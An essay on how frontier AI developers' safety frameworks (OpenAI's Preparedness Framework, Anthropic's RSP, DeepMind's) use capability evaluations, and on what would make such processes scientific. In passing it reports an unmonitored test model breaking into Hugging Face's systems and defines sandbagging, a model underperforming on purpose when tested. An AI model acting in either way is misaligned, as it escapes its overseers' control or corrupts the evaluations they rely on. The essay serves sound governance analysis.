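# Evidence-based governance of AI risk and what makes a safety process scientific

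## How AI developers came to call their risk management scientific

Evidence-based governance of AI risk means using evidence about what an AI model can do and how well its protections work to decide whether to train, use or release it. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have each published a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses severe risks and what it does about them. OpenAI has called its assessments science-based, and Google DeepMind describes its approach as scientific and evidence-based.

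OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A developer that wants to prevent such harm has to examine the model and work out what people could do with it, because it cannot wait for the harm to happen and then count cases, as a road safety agency counts crashes.

A chatbot that knows a good deal of microbiology could help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. To manage this risk, the developer first sets a capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which the risk becomes a serious worry. The threshold might be, for instance, that the chatbot gives such a person substantial help that other tools would not. The developer then runs capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether the chatbot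 has reached the threshold. One evaluation might consist of questions about how to rescue a failed laboratory procedure. If the chatbot has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance of harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, identity checks on users, or tighter security to prevent theft of the model. Filters sometimes fail and thieves sometimes get past security, so some risk remains even with safeguards. Someone has to decide whether this residual risk is small enough.

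### The first frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed that developers tie their safeguards to tested capabilities. OpenAI credits METR with the idea in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a policy, and its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. The policy was based on laboratory safety rules, which require stricter containment for more dangerous germs. Anthropic would similarly hold more capable models to stricter "AI Safety Levels".

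The policy also required Anthropic to test its models every three months and to keep a sixfold margin of scale, so that warning signs would appear well before the danger did. When the company reviewed its first year in October 2024, it found that its latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had also left out basic ways of eliciting a model's full ability, such as letting it try a question many times and keeping the best answer, or asking it to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests had not aimed to establish the sixfold margin, because Anthropic had no technique that could predict it with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and wrote more flexibility into the policy. The problem with the margin is more instructive than the three-day delay, because the company had promised a quantity that it did not know how to measure.

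OpenAI put the word "science" at the center of the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk "has fallen far short of where we need to be". Its central thesis was that a developer needs "science-based determinations" of when and how it can safely proceed. Aleksander Madry, then head of the company's four-person preparedness team, said in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, "We really need to have science."

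The beta covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. OpenAI would grade a model low, medium, high or critical on each, once before safeguards and once after, and record the grades on a scorecard. It would repeat the tests whenever "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, more than doubled. It could release a model only if every grade after safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if none was critical.

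Some of these grades were close to measurable. In cybersecurity, a medium rating meant that a model made attackers more productive, for example through a more than twofold time saving on key tasks. It is hard to think of a test for others, such as the high rating for persuasion, which meant a model as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent". OpenAI called its estimates of levels and thresholds "speculative" and said it would refine them as research came in. In 2023, then, "science-based" mainly meant that the company intended to build the tests, forecast where the risks were heading, and correct the thresholds as it learned.

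Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. The company committed to testing models often enough to get early warning. It called this approach "scientific" and "evidence-based" when it announced the third version in September 2025.

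In 2023, OpenAI described the decision about whether to proceed as one for science to settle, but by 2025 it was applying the term to the tests that inform the decision. In an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote of "science-driven assessments", and two months later it promised "science-backed evaluations" in version 2 of the framework. OpenAI did not announce this as a change, and it may be no more than loose wording, but the new wording accurately reflects how version 2 works.

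### One decision under OpenAI's version 2

Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, replaced the four grades with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open an unprecedented route. OpenAI now tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer tracks persuasion. It chose the three areas by five criteria, one of which is that the capability is measurable.

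Fortune (2025) reported the update as a loosening, because OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing a "high risk" one if it had taken appropriate steps. That is correct, but the two grades measure different things. The medium limit in the beta applied to the model with its safeguards on. In version 2, high describes what the model can do with them off, and the safeguards are assessed separately. OpenAI had a decent reason to separate the two. It had previously measured the risk after safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, and came to regard that method as flawed. A model that refuses every test question will score close to zero, even if a patient attacker can still talk it into answering. But an outsider could check the old limit against a scorecard, and can't do that with the new requirement that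 safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model but doesn't yet know whether it has reached the High threshold in biology. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI begins with automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations". The testers try to get the most out of the model, as an attacker would. They use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software around a model that lets it use tools or carry out long tasks). The biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. Since no test has anyone make a weapon, each one measures a proxy, a measurable substitute for something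 nobody can measure directly. For each test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold beforehand, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since users may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

OpenAI wants these tests to have "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real threshold crossings that set off an alarm. Calculating either requires a set of models already known to be above or below the threshold. The framework contains no figure for either.

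The test results go into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how people read them. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive is slower and more expensive work to check what the automated tests seemed to show, such as having experts try to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside evaluators.

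OpenAI writes that the determination "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so no score settles it alone. Its example of such evidence is information about how sound the test methods are. The group "may conclude" that a model is not at High if its scores stay below the indicative thresholds, but no rule obliges the group to find that the model is at High if they go above. OpenAI repeated the point about holistic judgment in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining in part that some tests can help to rule a capability out, but passing them does not show that a model has it. This is reasonable, because a model may do very well on written questions about laboratory work and be of little use to a beginner at the bench. But the same freedom would let a company explain away a score that it did not like. Version 2 does not specify how the group should weigh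 a bad test result against a reassuring expert opinion, or how sure the group has to be.

If the group finds that the model is at High, OpenAI needs a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each path, the evidence that they work, the residual risk and any notable limitations. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes better ones or a more limited release. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and that OpenAI announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new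 structure more sensible than the old but complains that the sections on safeguards generally contain nothing about the level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The complaint is fair, because version 2 relies heavily on the word "sufficiently" and OpenAI attaches no probability to it.

This process ends in a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and chair, and it can decide without them; in OpenAI's words, the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. Axios described much the same arrangement in 2023. Better tests would not change the fact that the person who judges whether the remaining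 risk is acceptable also runs the company that wants to sell the product.

OpenAI applied this process to a real model in August 2026, when it concluded that the unreleased Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity and paused work on it. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold because, given suitable tools and access, it could find unknown security holes and work out attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation. Version 2 had required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, because in April 2025 the company had not yet worked out what those were.

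### The versions in force in December 2026

Before that announcement, on 18 August, OpenAI had already said that the Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that it was rewriting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The two reasons were Astra and a break-in during testing, when an unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do, a mistake that capability evaluations are meant to prevent.

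It is also somewhat unclear who does the work. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite, version 3 of the Preparedness Framework, by early December 2026. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its protections from research to release but is not version 3. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report that OpenAI released with its newest models on 17 November, still uses version 2's tracked categories and its High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI rated both models, GPT-6.2 Astra and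 GPT-6.2 Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, and rated only Astra High for self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. So version 2 is still in use. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) introduced that document in May, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

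Anthropic completely rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has amended it since. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May. The third version of Google DeepMind's policy dates from September 2025.

These documents will change again, probably soon. OpenAI's procedure for Astra included tests, scores fixed in advance and a second round of evidence, and then a group of people inside the company made the decision. What would such a process need in order to deserve the word "scientific"?

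## What "evidence-based" and "scientific" can mean for a safety process

A developer that calls its safety process evidence-based or scientific may be making any of four claims. The weakest is that people look at data before they decide. A stronger claim is that the decision follows from the data under a rule written beforehand. The developer might also mean that its staff study the model scientifically, with controlled comparisons, honest estimates of error and serious attempts to prove themselves wrong. Or it might mean that it knows the size of the risk, much as an insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn next year. Readers could easily think a developer is claiming to know the risk when it can show only that it looked at data.

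Each of these can hold without the next. Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reads test scores and then makes a holistic judgment, so it consults data without following a rule. A developer could follow a strict rule, such as releasing any model that scores below 50% on a quiz, without anyone having checked whether the quiz measures anything dangerous. A team could run a flawless experiment on whether a chatbot helps students plan a laboratory procedure and still not know how likely an attack is, since that also depends on how many people want to carry one out.

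In OpenAI's pause over Astra, a threshold affected a decision while the size of the risk was unknown. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, found only that the company could not rule out the Critical level, and OpenAI paused internal work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The other reason for that pause was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behave as intended.

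OpenAI had published the Critical threshold sixteen months earlier, so a limit set in advance did influence an expensive decision. But the company gave no probability of harm in either announcement, and it chose its cautious standard, "cannot rule out," at the time it needed one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the word "science" in another way, describing the Preparedness Framework as partly a means to "advance the science of managing severe risks". This is a decent research goal, but a company can help build a science long before it bases its own decisions on it.

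### Attempts to say what science is

The best-known account of what makes a theory scientific is in the philosopher Karl Popper's lecture *Science* (1957). In 1919, while doing social work in Vienna with the psychologist Alfred Adler, Popper told him about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler could presumably now add this case to that experience.

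Popper objected that Adler's psychological theory could explain any behavior. It could attribute both a man's pushing a child into the water to drown it and another man's risking his life to save the child to feelings of inferiority, because the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, predicted that the sun bends passing starlight, so that stars near the sun in the sky should appear slightly out of place by an amount anyone could calculate. If the shift had been absent, the theory would have been refuted. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed such stars during the eclipse of 1919 and found the shift.

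Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, and that a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky. People can always rescue a refuted theory by adding an assumption after the fact, but this makes the theory harder to test.

A developer can easily defend a safety claim the way Adler defended his theory, by interpreting every result as support for it. Suppose a model fails a test of hacking ability, and its developer concludes that it can't hack. The next model passes, and the developer concludes that the answers must have leaked into the training data and that this model can't hack either. Either explanation might be correct, but it is a problem if the developer has an explanation for every score and checks none of them.

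In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), Larry Laudan argued that Popper's rule lets in too much. Flat-earthers, astrologers and people hunting for Bigfoot all count as scientific under it if they name some observation that would change their minds. Other proposed criteria do no better. If careful testing is what makes work scientific, then carpenters, who have excellent evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint, are more scientific than many cosmologists. A useful criterion would have to fit every science and nothing else, and Laudan thought the sciences differ too much in how well evidence supports them for that to be possible. He recommended asking whether a belief is well founded instead of whether it is scientific.

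Not all philosophers agreed with Laudan. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes a revival of the debate after a volume of replies to him, and Massimo Pigliucci writes that philosophers still treat the question as open. But Laudan's advice is good for safety claims however the debate is resolved. "This model cannot help a beginner make a weapon" is falsifiable, so it satisfies Popper's rule even if it is false. Anyone deciding on a release needs to know whether people have seriously tried to refute it and failed.

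In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton looked at how scientists organize themselves to find what is distinctive about science, and described four norms. Under these norms, scientists judge claims by "preestablished impersonal criteria", regardless of who makes them. They share their findings and regard secrecy as a breach. They are disinterested, in a sense I explain below. They also practice organized skepticism, which means that they suspend judgment and examine every belief by evidence and logic, including beliefs that people in other institutions would rather not question.

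Merton attributed scientists' disinterestedness to the checks they face from rivals, not to unusual honesty, for which he saw no good evidence. He thought fraud was rare in science because rivals check one another's results, so cheating rarely succeeds. Few people would now call fraud as rare as Merton did, but his point about checking does not depend on that. He expected experts to abuse their authority more where they deal mainly with laypeople and their peers lose control over them. That concern applies to AI companies too. A developer's safety staff may be sincere, but they report to a company that sells to the public, and their peers elsewhere often cannot rerun their tests.

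### When good evidence comes from somewhere else

Evidence-based medicine ranks kinds of evidence by how far doctors should trust them. Randomized controlled trials rank near the top. In these trials, researchers assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so that other differences between the groups should even out. The Scottish body that writes health service guidelines gives its A grade to a treatment backed by at least one top-rated trial or review of trials that is "directly applicable to the target population".

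The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012) that this last condition is the hard one. A good trial shows that a treatment works somewhere, but a policymaker wants to know whether it will work here. Cartwright's main example is a program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that fed children and taught their mothers about nutrition. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programs with half to three-quarters of the decline. Bangladesh copied the program. After six years, malnutrition was as common in areas with the program as in areas without it, even though caregivers in the program areas had learned more about caring for children.

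The usual explanation is that families in Bangladesh often gave the child the project's food and passed the child's normal share to someone else, whereas in India the project's food had been extra food for the child. The teaching also went to the wrong people, because men did the shopping and in many joint households the mother-in-law ran the kitchen.

Cartwright uses a simple equation to show why a trial's result may not hold elsewhere. For each person, let the outcome be Y = a + bX + W, where X is 1 if the person gets the treatment and 0 if not, a is a starting level, and W covers causes that act separately from the treatment. The treatment's effect, b, differs from person to person because it depends on the circumstances the treatment needs in order to work. An ideal trial measures the average of b among its participants. If those circumstances are less common elsewhere, the average will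 be different there, however well the researchers ran the trial.

The average can also mislead in the other direction, which is more worrying for safety. In *Are RCTs the gold standard?*, Cartwright points out that a treatment with no average effect in a trial may still help some people and hinder others. A chatbot that confuses most beginners but greatly helps a few could look harmless on average, even though the few it helps are the ones to worry about.

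Cartwright also warns that a rigorous argument can support its conclusion no more strongly than its weakest premise is supported. If a safety argument needs ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. The conclusion might still be true for other reasons, but the argument gives much less assurance than any single premise would suggest.

### Questions that experiments cannot settle

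Some questions of fact can be stated in the language of science, but science cannot answer them with any practical experiment. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called these questions "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972).

Weinberg's first example concerns low doses of radiation. In mice, a dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators of the time accepted, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Researchers would need about eight billion mice to detect that increase directly at the usual 95% confidence, and 195 million even at 60% confidence. They can extrapolate from higher doses, but only by relying on the assumption they wanted to test.

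To calculate how likely a catastrophic reactor accident is, engineers list the ways components could fail, estimate how often each failure happens, and combine the figures. Weinberg gives a typical result of one accident in ten million reactor-years. To check it, someone would have to run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years, and even then would expect to see only about one accident. A worse problem is that nobody can prove the engineers thought of every possible failure.

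AI risk has the same problem, perhaps more severely, because a clever attacker looks for the failures that nobody listed. It also shares two other difficulties on Weinberg's list. First, scientists are bad at predicting what a particular person will do, and one malicious user may matter more than a million ordinary ones. Second, no experiment can show how much risk is worth accepting, since that is a question about values.

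A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, usefully pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. Researchers may well learn how closely a written biology test predicts success in a laboratory. They are much less likely to be able to measure the yearly chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, and a developer should not suggest that a few more tests would close that gap.

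Weinberg thought that a scientist's most important duty in such disputes was to make clear where the science ends. He complained that neither side in the debate over low-level radiation was quite willing to admit that the question was unresolvable.

### Five tests for a safety process

These arguments do not add up to a definition of science. They do give good reasons to check five things about a safety claim:

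1. The developer stated its threshold or prediction in advance.
2. The result could have gone against the developer.
3. The test measures what the developer says it measures, and the developer knows how large the error may be.
4. Outsiders can check the work.
5. The result binds the decision.

Stating the standard in advance matters because people who have already seen a result can usually find a standard that it meets. Medical researchers address this by preregistering trials. Before a trial starts, they record in a public registry which outcome they will measure and how they will analyze it. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its makers measure twenty independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks like a success is about 64%. If they have to name a single outcome beforehand, the chance of a false positive on that outcome is 5%.

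A safety framework with published thresholds works somewhat like a preregistered trial, except that a drug company hopes to find an effect, while an AI developer hopes to find no dangerous ability. The easiest way to find nothing is to test half-heartedly, so the developer needs to fix the testing effort in advance as well as the pass mark, including the tools the model gets, the number of attempts and the time the testers spend. It should also put the dated plan where outsiders can see it, because it could change a private plan without anyone knowing.

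The best objection to setting thresholds early is that people will often set bad ones. Anthropic, for example, acknowledged that key assumptions behind its policy had not fully worked out, according to AI News' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* (2026). It described a "zone of ambiguity" around its idea that predefined thresholds could give the industry a clear signal to act. A developer shouldn't keep a threshold that everyone knows is wrong, but it can change the threshold before the next test, record the date and reason, and report the old result under the old threshold.

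The requirement that a test result could go against the developer follows Popper's eclipse example. If a test for a dangerous capability is too hard for any current model to pass, its results will reassure people whatever the model can do. The standard objection is that no single result refutes anything, because every test also relies on background assumptions. For example, a model might have scored high because someone leaked the answers. That may be true, but the team should then test that explanation, for example by giving the model newly written questions.

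Several predictions together can also provide stronger evidence than one alone. Cartwright describes how the economist Angus Deaton defended the view that poor health causes low income, against the rival view that low status causes poor health through stress. Deaton reasoned that if illness lowers income by keeping people from work, the link between income and death should be much weaker among retired people, and also weaker among women, who at the time had looser ties to paid work. American mortality data matched both predictions. These results didn't prove Deaton's view, but the rival theory gave no reason to expect them. A developer who believes that a model knows biology only from books could likewise predict where such a model should fail, then check whether it does.

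Safety claims that seem precise most often go wrong on validity or error. The project's food in Bangladesh was not extra food, and a high score on a biology quiz may not be real help to a beginner. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Even a valid test has error. If 300 attempts to get past a filter all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million attempts would produce ten thousand successes.

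A fair objection is that this standard would exclude some of the best evidence available. Cartwright accepts that expert judgment can be extremely reliable, even though nobody can list the conditions under which it is. If a veteran virologist reads a chatbot's answers and says "this would get a student past the hard part," the developer has learned something important, even without an error bar. The developer should use the judgment and say that its error is unknown, which is what Weinberg asked of scientists.

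Outside checking follows from Merton's account of why scientists behave well, and Weinberg offers some evidence that it also improves safety. American engineers added one safety system after another to reactors, in a country where the public could take part in debates over them. The Soviet public had no such right, and Soviet pressurized water reactors had no containment shells until shortly before Weinberg wrote. Soviet engineers had insisted that the accident those shells guard against was not credible. Weinberg gave public debate some of the credit for the American precautions, though a strong expert committee on reactor safety may also explain the difference.

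Full openness would be a mistake for AI, because publishing weapons questions with their answers could help people who want to cause harm. Developers could also train their models on the published set. These risks justify limiting review to vetted reviewers, but they don't justify having no reviewers. Anthropic moved in this direction in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, the power to request external review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in effect since 8 July and has separate provisions on choosing reviewers and on their access. However, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the February version, the research organization GovAI judged that the reports still relied largely on what the company says about itself.

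It is misleading to call a release decision evidence-based if the release would go ahead whatever the tests showed. The requirement that results bind the decision has little to do with science, since a company could do superb research and then ignore it. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the safety group, as the previous section described.

The opposing case is strong. Evidence alone cannot settle how much risk to accept, and Weinberg himself held that such choices belong to politics. A binding rule can also force a bad decision if its threshold is wrong, and companies break rules that become too burdensome. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), complained that Anthropic's rewrite of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. GovAI preferred that the company be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments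 it would not follow in practice.

Both are right, and making the result binding only by default could address most of the difficulty. A high score would block release unless a named person overrode it and published the reasons. Leaders could still correct a bad rule, and everyone else would find out about each override.

### Reasonable without being scientific

A process can fail several of these tests and still be a sensible way to manage risk. Laudan recalls Aristotle's shipbuilder, who can make a seaworthy vessel without a theory of why wood floats. Weinberg's engineers have deadlines and budgets and must act on incomplete data. If they are unsure how a new alloy will behave under strain, they make the part thicker than they think it needs to be. They do research partly to avoid paying for the extra metal.

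AI developers can do the same. After the events of August 2026, OpenAI required stronger isolation for code that its models write and monitored far more of its training. It estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the training being monitored. OpenAI could see that these measures were worthwhile without knowing the probability of another break-in.

In Weinberg's account of radiation standards, scientists could not settle whether the permitted emissions from reactors did harm, but much of the dispute went away after engineers learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth as much or less. An AI developer with poor measurements can similarly spend heavily on protection and reasonably describe this as being careful. It should not relax its protections based on those measurements and describe that decision as scientific.

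### An invented claim

Suppose a developer announces that "rigorous scientific testing" shows its new chatbot gives beginners no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. The testing consisted of 200 written questions about failed laboratory procedures. In March, a manager wrote in an internal memo that a score of 60% would be a warning sign. In May, the chatbot scored 56%. One tester then let it try each question ten times and kept the best answer, which raised the score to 67%. The team left this result out of the announcement because it thought the method unrealistic.

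The memo has some value because the manager wrote it before the test. But it did not specify the number of attempts, so the team could choose between 56% and 67% after seeing both. The team may be right that ten attempts are unrealistic, because a beginner might not know which of ten answers to trust. It could have tested this by showing some beginners the ten answers and asking them to choose, but instead it explained away the unfavorable result.

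Even the 56% score is imprecise. With 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the chatbot's true score could be anywhere from 49% to 63%, a range that includes the warning line. The developer let a university laboratory read the questions but did not give it a version of the chatbot with the refusals switched off, so the laboratory could criticize the quiz but could not repeat the test. The chief executive was free to release the chatbot at any score. The developer can truthfully say that it looked at data before it decided, but "rigorous scientific testing" implies much more than that.

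Much of this would be easy to fix. The developer could publish the next plan before testing, allow ten attempts from the start, give the laboratory proper access and agree to explain any override publicly. Using 2,000 questions instead of 200 would shrink the margin of error to about two points. But more questions of the same kind would not show whether a chatbot that scores 56% on them can help a beginner do the lab work.

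## Measurability: turning a feared harm into something that can be tested

A developer who uses a quiz score to estimate the risk of a feared attack makes a series of substitutions, and each one depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

### From a feared attack to a test score

OpenAI has published most of the steps it uses to get from the fear of biological weapons to a test. It starts with the harm, an attack that kills or gravely injures thousands of people. It then needs a threat model, which is an account of who might cause the harm and how. For its High threshold, OpenAI considers novices outside any government, and it expects that a model able to help them would make attacks with known weapons more likely and more frequent. This assumes that these people are held back mainly by a lack of knowledge and skill. If most of them fail because they can't get the materials or lose their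 nerve, a model's help with microbiology would add less risk than feared.

OpenAI derives a capability from the threat model, namely meaningful help to novices, and uses it to define its High threshold. Fixing the year of comparison at 2021 makes sense because if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before it, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model looking dangerous. But with a fixed year, a model can reach High while adding nothing to what people already get from a rival's model. OpenAI also doesn't put a number on "meaningful". And help depends on the person as well as the model, since a correct explanation is of little use to someone who can't tell which step went wrong.

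As proxies for this help, OpenAI tests how well a model supplies sensitive information at the five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and how well it uses relevant tools, for example to order precursor materials online. This assumes that a model that does well on these tests would also be good at helping a novice. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons too. Those tests could miss chemical weapons capabilities in a model that is much better at chemistry than at biology.

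A proxy becomes a test when someone writes the questions, chooses the settings and decides how to grade the answers. The test is informative only if the questions are a fair sample of the problems a weapon maker would face, the grader can recognize a good answer, and the model performs as well as it can. A model that detects that it is being tested might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

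The final step is to choose the indicative threshold, the score that will count as a warning. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and version 2 of OpenAI's framework gives no scores for its biology tests. The score that human experts get is an obvious choice, but it may not indicate practical skill in a model. It does so fairly well in people, because a virologist who can diagnose a failed procedure on paper has usually carried out hundreds of them. A language model has only read about the procedures, so its score may reflect nothing more than wide reading.

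The developer starts with a harm and chooses a test score to indicate it, then later has to reason from the score back to the harm. If it announces that a model scored below the threshold and therefore would not make an attack more likely, it is relying on every assumption that links the score to the harm.

### Capability and risk

Even a perfect test of capability would not measure risk, which also depends on how many people want to do harm, whether they can get the model, how well its safeguards work and how well the world can defend itself. A simple formula shows how these fit together:

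Extra attacks per year = N × a × s × Δp × d

N is the number of people who would try in a year, a is the share of them who get access to the model, and s is the share of those who get past its safeguards. Δp is how much the model's help raises a person's chance of making a working weapon. The last factor, d, is the share of working weapons that police and public health services fail to stop.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 people a year attempt an attack, half of them get access to the model, a tenth of those get past the safeguards, the model adds two percentage points to their chance of success (Δp), and defenders stop half of the weapons. The result is 0.1 extra attacks a year, or one every ten years. If the developer builds a filter that only one person in a hundred can get past, the figure falls to one a century, even though the model is the same. If ten times as many people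 try with the original safeguards in place, it rises to one a year. Capability evaluations concern only Δp, which they measure indirectly.

The formula is too simple because the factors affect one another. Someone skilled enough to get past a filter is probably also more likely to succeed in the laboratory. A more capable model can also improve the defenses, most clearly in cybersecurity, where attackers and owners can use the same skill to find a vulnerability, whether to exploit it or fix it. OpenAI says its concern about the High cybersecurity threshold is that automation may upset the balance between attack and defense, and testing the model alone cannot show which side will gain more.

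Developers still have a good reason to begin with capability. They can study it in their own laboratories before release, without knowing anything about terrorists. And if Δp is zero, the product is zero. OpenAI relied on this argument until 2025, when it wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Once a model can give real help, the developer has to argue from the other factors. OpenAI's list of possible arguments for safety against malicious users matches these factors quite closely: the model resists attempts to get around its refusals, monitors catch misuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access.

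### Does the test measure what it is supposed to measure?

Construct validity is a term from psychology, where researchers had a similar problem. Nobody can see intelligence or anxiety directly, so a psychologist who writes a questionnaire has to show that the answers reflect the trait and not, for instance, how well people read. As evidence, the questions should cover the whole trait, and the scores should agree with other measures of it, not merely reflect a different trait, and predict what people later do.

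The last kind of evidence is the hardest to get for dangerous capabilities, because nobody can check whether high-scoring models lead to more weapons. To get the other kinds, developers could compare models' scores on a biology quiz with their performance on harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills, or see whether two quizzes by different experts rank models in the same order.

AI researchers often neglect even basic checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, from leading conferences. Only 16% came with statistical tests or uncertainty estimates for comparing models. Around half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't clearly define it. And 27% used convenience samples, or material that was easy to get, such as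 questions from existing exams. Exams that ban calculators tend to use easy numbers, so a model could do well on their questions and still make mistakes with larger numbers.

These were mostly academic benchmarks, and a developer's private weapons tests may be better, but outsiders often can't check. It would be odd to assume that safety teams avoid mistakes so common among the researchers they hire from.

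*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) helps explain how the mistakes happen. It separates the broad idea, an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting scores. AI researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the instrument. In biology, that would mean writing questions to test whether a model "helps people make weapons" without first settling which people, which weapons and how much help. Without that definition, nobody can say whether a question belongs in the test.

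In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for safety benchmarks that mostly measure general capability. They took the scores of many models on many benchmarks and calculated the single component that explained most of the variation, which they treated as general capability. This component largely explained the scores on many benchmarks that researchers had presented as tests of safety. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when its model had only become more capable. Some correlation with general capability is natural in tests of dangerous capability, since a more capable model probably does know more about viruses. But if a biology test ranks models exactly as a general exam would, it measures little that is specific to biology.

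In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), Weidinger, Raji, Wallach and colleagues drew on fields such as aviation and drug development to argue that measures of AI should apply to performance in real use, that researchers should keep refining them, and that the work needs lasting institutions and norms. Refining a test conflicts with fixing thresholds in advance. A developer that replaces a poor test should run both the old and new tests on at least one model, so that readers can see whether a change in the score came from the model or the test.

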